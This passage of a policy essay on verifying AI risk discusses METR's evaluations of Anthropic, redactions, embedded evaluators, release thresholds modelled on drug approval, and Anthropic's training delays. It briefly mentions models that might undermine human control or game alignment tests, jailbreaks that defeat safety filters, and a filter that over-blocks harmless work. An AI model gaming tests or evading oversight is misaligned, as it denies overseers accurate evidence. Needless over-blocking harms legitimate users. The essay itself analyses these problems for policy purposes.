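Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. She adds that no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions.

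She would therefore have evaluators work more like scientists than auditors, forming hypotheses about the risk, testing them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Companies could then copy one another's methods, since they learn about their rivals' work mainly from public documents. Scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate, and readers could judge whether the evaluators had done well.

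The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had earlier made a similar complaint about safety cases, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues answer that collecting evidence about risks is the purpose of a proper safety case, so the disagreement seems smaller than it sounds. But Cotra's view creates a problem for any law that requires proof now, because a regulator can't hold a company to a standard of evidence that nobody has worked out. The regulator could still demand the raw results, which would be useful even if the company's conclusions weren't.

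METR's November report showed how hard it is to check a developer's own case. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR acknowledged that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

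The second reason is serious. The biology company would face it too, since publishing the jailbreaks that beat its filter would help attackers. But a company can also use this reason to hide embarrassing results, and the public can't tell when it does. It would help to have a second evaluator or a government agency read the full text and judge whether each redaction was justified.

### Evaluators inside the companies

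In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees' access. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are better than those of METR's earlier reviews in some ways but not all.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
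|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact |
| METR's November review of Anthropic's argument on AI research | Unpublished report, internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No veto; can require narrow redactions |
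| Four groups at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to and free use of their models, according to KSL. This is better than having developers pay for their own audits, as they would under Anthropic's draft bill. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work still has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

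Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. He also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

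Anthropic's search of its 481 million transcripts illustrates the complaint about the number of evaluators. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer examination. Six people each reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need about 3,200 working days, or more than 12 years. Anthropic used Claude for the closer examination, and evaluators will probably have to use AI models too, which means trusting the kind of system they are supposed to be checking. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up, while another called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

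Neither company's arrangement lets the evaluators stop a release. At Anthropic, that decision stays with its executives, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic likens the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can only publish what it finds and hope that customers, investors or officials respond. Under the bills before Congress, evaluators would have to report some dangers to the government but couldn't block a model.

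Publishing findings still gives evaluators real power, and METR has used it to contradict Anthropic publicly. Publication works best when people inside the company want to hear bad news. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, then resigned. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that people need to look beyond particular rules and laws to the companies' culture. Haddon-Cave had found much the same at the Ministry of Defence, where the Nimrod had the safety case, independent adviser and formal approval that the rules called for.

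## Which mistakes cost more, and what that implies for the default

Even a thorough outside review may leave it uncertain whether the biology filter will last. Whoever decides on deployment can then make one of two mistakes: releasing a model whose filter later fails, or withholding one whose filter would have lasted.

Let *H* be the loss from releasing a model whose safeguard fails, and *B* the loss from holding back a model whose safeguard would have held. If the chance of failure is *p*, releasing costs *pH* on average and holding back costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Releasing is the better choice when

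$$pH < (1-p)B, \quad \text{so} \quad p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If *H* is 99 times *B*, the company should release only if the chance of failure is below 1%. If the two losses are equal, the limit is 50%. Every burden and standard of proof therefore implies a view of how the losses compare, whether or not legislators had one in mind.

| Who must prove what | The model is released if the chance of failure is | Implied losses |
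|---|---|---|
| The company, that the filter is 99% likely to hold | at most 1% | *H* is 99 times *B* |
| The company, that the filter is 95% likely to hold | at most 5% | *H* is 19 times *B* |
| Either side, on "more likely than not" | below about 50% | *H* equals *B* |
| An objector, that the filter is 95% likely to fail | below 95% | *B* is 19 times *H* |

Testing can't resolve every disagreement about a release. Suppose two reviewers agree that the filter has a 2% chance of failing. One thinks *H* is nine times *B*, which gives a limit of 10%, and would release the model. The other thinks *H* is 99 times *B*, which gives a limit of 1%, and would not. More red-teaming would change their estimate of *p*, but it wouldn't help them estimate how bad an attack would be or how much good the model would do.

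### Harm that can't be undone

Suppose a failed filter does 10 units of harm a month, and holding back a good model does 1 unit of harm a month for a year, so *B* is 12. If the company notices the failure and switches the model off after four months, *H* is 40 and the limit is 12/52, or about 23%. If people have downloaded the weights and the harm continues for ten years, *H* is 1,200 and the limit falls to about 1%.

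A delay is usually easier to reverse, because a company can release a model in March that it held back in January. But some losses from delay are permanent too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

### Waiting to learn more

The rule so far compares releasing a model now with never releasing it. Often the company can wait three months, test the filter further and then decide. Let *b* be the cost of that wait if the filter turns out to be good. If the tests would reveal every bad filter, releasing immediately is better only when

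$$p < \frac{b}{b+H}$$

Suppose *H* is 99 times *B*, and waiting loses a twentieth of *B*. The limit for immediate release drops from 1% to about 1 in 2,000, or about 1 in 1,000 if the tests would catch only half of the bad filters. A filter with a 0.5% chance of failing would then be good enough to release if the only alternative were to abandon the model, but not if the company could spend three months testing it.

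This argument depends on somebody learning something during the wait. When a new chemical sits unexamined in the EPA's queue, the delay hurts its maker and customers, but the EPA knows no more at the end. Holding products back by default is therefore much easier to defend if the regulator has enough staff to examine them during the wait.

### A rival that releases anyway

If a rival is about to release a similar model, some of the harm will happen whatever the company does. But customers can also get some of the benefit from the rival. Let *v* be the share of the harm that would happen anyway, and *u* the share of the benefit that people would get anyway. The limit becomes

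$$p < \frac{(1-u)B}{(1-u)B + (1-v)H}$$

Suppose *H* is 99 times *B*, and 90% of the harm would happen anyway because of a rival's model. If the rival's model provides none of the benefit, the limit rises from 1% to about 9%. If it also provides 90% of the benefit, the limit stays at 1%. A rival's release therefore justifies taking more risk only if it accounts for a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. Companies that point to their rivals' weak safeguards seldom mention that those rivals also provide some of the benefit.

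The collective-action argument in Anthropic's policy adds another downside to holding back, since a careless rival may take the lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives an example. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when a careful company leads and 60% when anyone else does, that company makes things worse by stopping alone. But its decision might persuade others to stop. If a general halt removed the danger, the company would reduce the risk by stopping whenever this had more than a 50% chance of leading to a general halt. A short delay is easier to justify because the company may keep its lead.

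### What the 1962 drug law cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) estimated what Americans lost when Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman used prices and sales to estimate how much buyers valued new drugs beyond what they paid for them. One year's new drugs gave buyers about $52 million of this extra value annually before the law and about $10 million after it. Assuming that these benefits would continue indefinitely and discounting future years at 10%, he estimated a loss of about $420 million for each year's new drugs.

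He then subtracted what the law saved people by keeping useless drugs off the market. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for their new drugs should have dropped once doctors had four years' experience with them. Demand hardly fell, and he estimated the waste at only $0.4 million in a drug's first year. The net loss came to about $400 million a year, or about $330 million if a drug's benefits lasted only 15 years. He compared the law to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases, but warned readers not to take the estimates too literally.

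McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) challenged the article in a comment in the same journal. Peltzman's own numbers show some of its weaknesses. Introductions of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. His statistical model, fitted to 15 years of data, predicted that they would recover to about 41 a year, so he blamed the law for a shortfall of 25 a year. If they had instead stayed at 27, the law would account for a drop of only about 11 a year. But a comparison with Britain supports a large effect. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

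The estimate of waste is harder to believe. Doctors kept prescribing the pre-1962 drugs that the FDA later judged ineffective, so steady sales are weak evidence that a drug works. Peltzman also left drug safety out of this calculation, so his figure doesn't count the benefit of preventing another thalidomide. It is mostly an estimate of *B*, with much of *H* missing.

A later paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, found unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. Delaying a vaccine by a few months during a pandemic does far more harm than delaying another painkiller.

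### A different error rate for each disease

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how the standard of proof for a drug should vary with the disease. Drug trials normally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work (the 5% rule, split evenly between mistakes in each direction), whether the drug treats a fatal cancer or a mild complaint.

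One study compared the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects to the harm of rejecting a drug that works. It set the harm of side effects at 0.07 per patient for every drug, on a scale where death is 1. It measured the harm of rejecting a good drug by the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and disability among Americans who had it in 2010. It then calculated which trial size and error rate would minimize total harm.

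| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% rate was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and too lax for the other five. A conventional trial would be best only for a rare and mild disease, with roughly 15,000 to 25,000 patients and a severity of 0.02 to 0.04. In the published version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the best rate at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

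These percentages differ from the *p* in the decision rule. The rule would approve a pancreatic cancer drug if the chance that it was useless were below 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or about 91%. For prostate cancer the limit would be about 42%. The error rates in the table are much lower because the trials are large, so there is rarely much doubt afterward about whether a drug works.

The results also depend on the assumption that half of the drugs entering these trials work. In that case, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed would be useless. If only one in ten worked, about 72% of the drugs that passed the same trial would be useless. The calculation also leaves out the difficulty, seen with Makena, of running further trials once a drug is on sale.

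The FDA has moved some way toward this kind of reasoning by publishing draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. But the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) points out that the guidance's first proposed approach still sets the trial's success criteria by the rate of false approvals.

The biology filter differs from a cancer drug in who is harmed if it fails. A patient with pancreatic cancer may gain from an untested drug and will suffer if it fails, so doctors can ask patients which mistake they fear more. An AI company and its customers get most of the benefit of a quick release, but the victims of an attack might never have used the model, so the customers' opinion is not enough to set the ratio of *H* to *B*.

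### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers have argued about this default for decades under the name of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a mild version, under which governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against damage that could be serious or irreversible. It doesn't assign the burden of proof. The Wingspread Declaration, issued by a group of scientists, officials and activists in 1998, puts that burden on an activity's proponent "rather than the public" whenever the activity threatens health or the environment.

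The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguishes stricter and looser versions of such a rule. Under the strict version, which he calls prohibitory, a government bans an activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk. Under a looser version, the activity may go ahead without that proof if it uses the best available technology. The biology company could release its model under this looser version without proving that the filter will last, as long as no better filter was available.

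Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts mild versions like Rio's but argues that a strong version gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Strict drug testing protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. He also cites a proposal to lower the limit for arsenic in American drinking water, which would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives. The head of the EPA feared that the cost would lead people to dig private wells, where the water contained more arsenic.

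Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people ignore some of the risks. They notice losses from a new product more readily than benefits they never received, and they tend to trust what is natural or familiar. In the decision rule, they treat *B* as zero, which makes the limit zero too, so no product with any chance of failure could go on sale.

Defenders of precaution can accept that *B* is above zero and reply that the two risks often differ greatly in size. If one mistake delays a useful product by a few months and the other could start a pandemic, *H* is so much larger than *B* that the proponent should have to show that *p* is tiny. Sunstein himself writes that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. He adds that people willingly pay to avoid a small chance of a very large loss, even when the payment slightly exceeds the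 expected loss. A government that shares this preference would give *H* extra weight.

This is a good reply for the biology filter, as long as waiting doesn't risk its own catastrophe. Amodei fears it does, because an authoritarian state might get ahead during a pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks America's lead over China is large enough to make this worry manageable. He asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. The answer would show how much of Amodei's *B* comes from rivals and how much from the benefits everyone would lose.

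### The Mythos delay

Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make one generally available until June. In a reply to Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic first offered these models only to a limited set of partners, for defense against cyberattacks. This let many companies secure their systems before models with such abilities became widely available. Anthropic also used the time to strengthen its safeguards. Amodei thought the company had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead.

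This wait reduced *H* itself, because attackers could not later use the weaknesses that partners had repaired. It was also less of a loss than withholding the models from everyone, since the partners could still use them. Anthropic's lead helped too, because the partners would have lost most of their head start if a rival had released an equally capable model in March.

But Amodei gave no figure for the lost revenue or the number of attacks prevented, and he was defending his company's record at the time. The delay didn't end the argument about safety, since the government suspended access to the models days after the June release.

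Strict safeguards also have drawbacks after release. In the same reply, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's biology filter blocks enough harmless work that biologists joke about it, and that competitors advertise their more permissive models. A filter can therefore add to *B* every day it is in use, even if nobody delays the model's release.

### Six weeks in the winter of 2026

Amodei announced on November 30 that the next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, would start in January instead of November. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights against theft. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so Anthropic should lose less than six weeks of progress. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more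 than 100 others. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it had also fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay had set Anthropic back at all, since the company might have just finished pretraining other models and had plenty of work to do on them anyway. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but investors may have been reacting to other news in the same essay.

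The separate pause in releasing new frontier models could set Anthropic back more, because it has no announced end. Anthropic wants to improve its misuse filters before resuming releases. It also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. When several leading companies slow down together, each loses less ground to the others.

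Nobody has published an estimate of how much the six weeks will reduce the chance of a disaster, but a rough calculation shows how small a reduction would justify the delay. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If these cures would save a million lives a year, postponing all of them by six weeks would lead to about 115,000 more deaths. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the delay would prevent more deaths on average than it causes as long as it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 1 in 8,700.

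This probably overstates the harm from the delay, since other companies are working on the same cures and new treatments need years of trials. But someone who thinks better security in January won't change the risk would still call the delay a waste, while someone who expects it to lower the risk by one percentage point would want a much longer delay.

Estimates of the overall danger are just as contentious. The commenter who compared careful and careless leaders says Amodei has repeatedly put the chance that AI ends in disaster at around 15% to 25%. If nobody else were building such systems, the decision rule would justify going ahead at those odds only if a disaster were at most about three to six times as bad as giving up AI. Most people would consider it far worse. Amodei's case for continuing therefore seems to depend heavily on the fact that rivals are building AI too, and on his belief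 that careful work can make the risk very small. thezvi complains that he asserts this belief without arguing for it.

American law doesn't settle these disagreements, so each company acts on its own estimates. Anthropic judged that both delays were worthwhile. A rival that estimates a lower *H*, or cares less about harm to people who aren't its customers, may release an equally dangerous model without waiting. A law that held such models back by default would require the rival to persuade someone outside the company before release.
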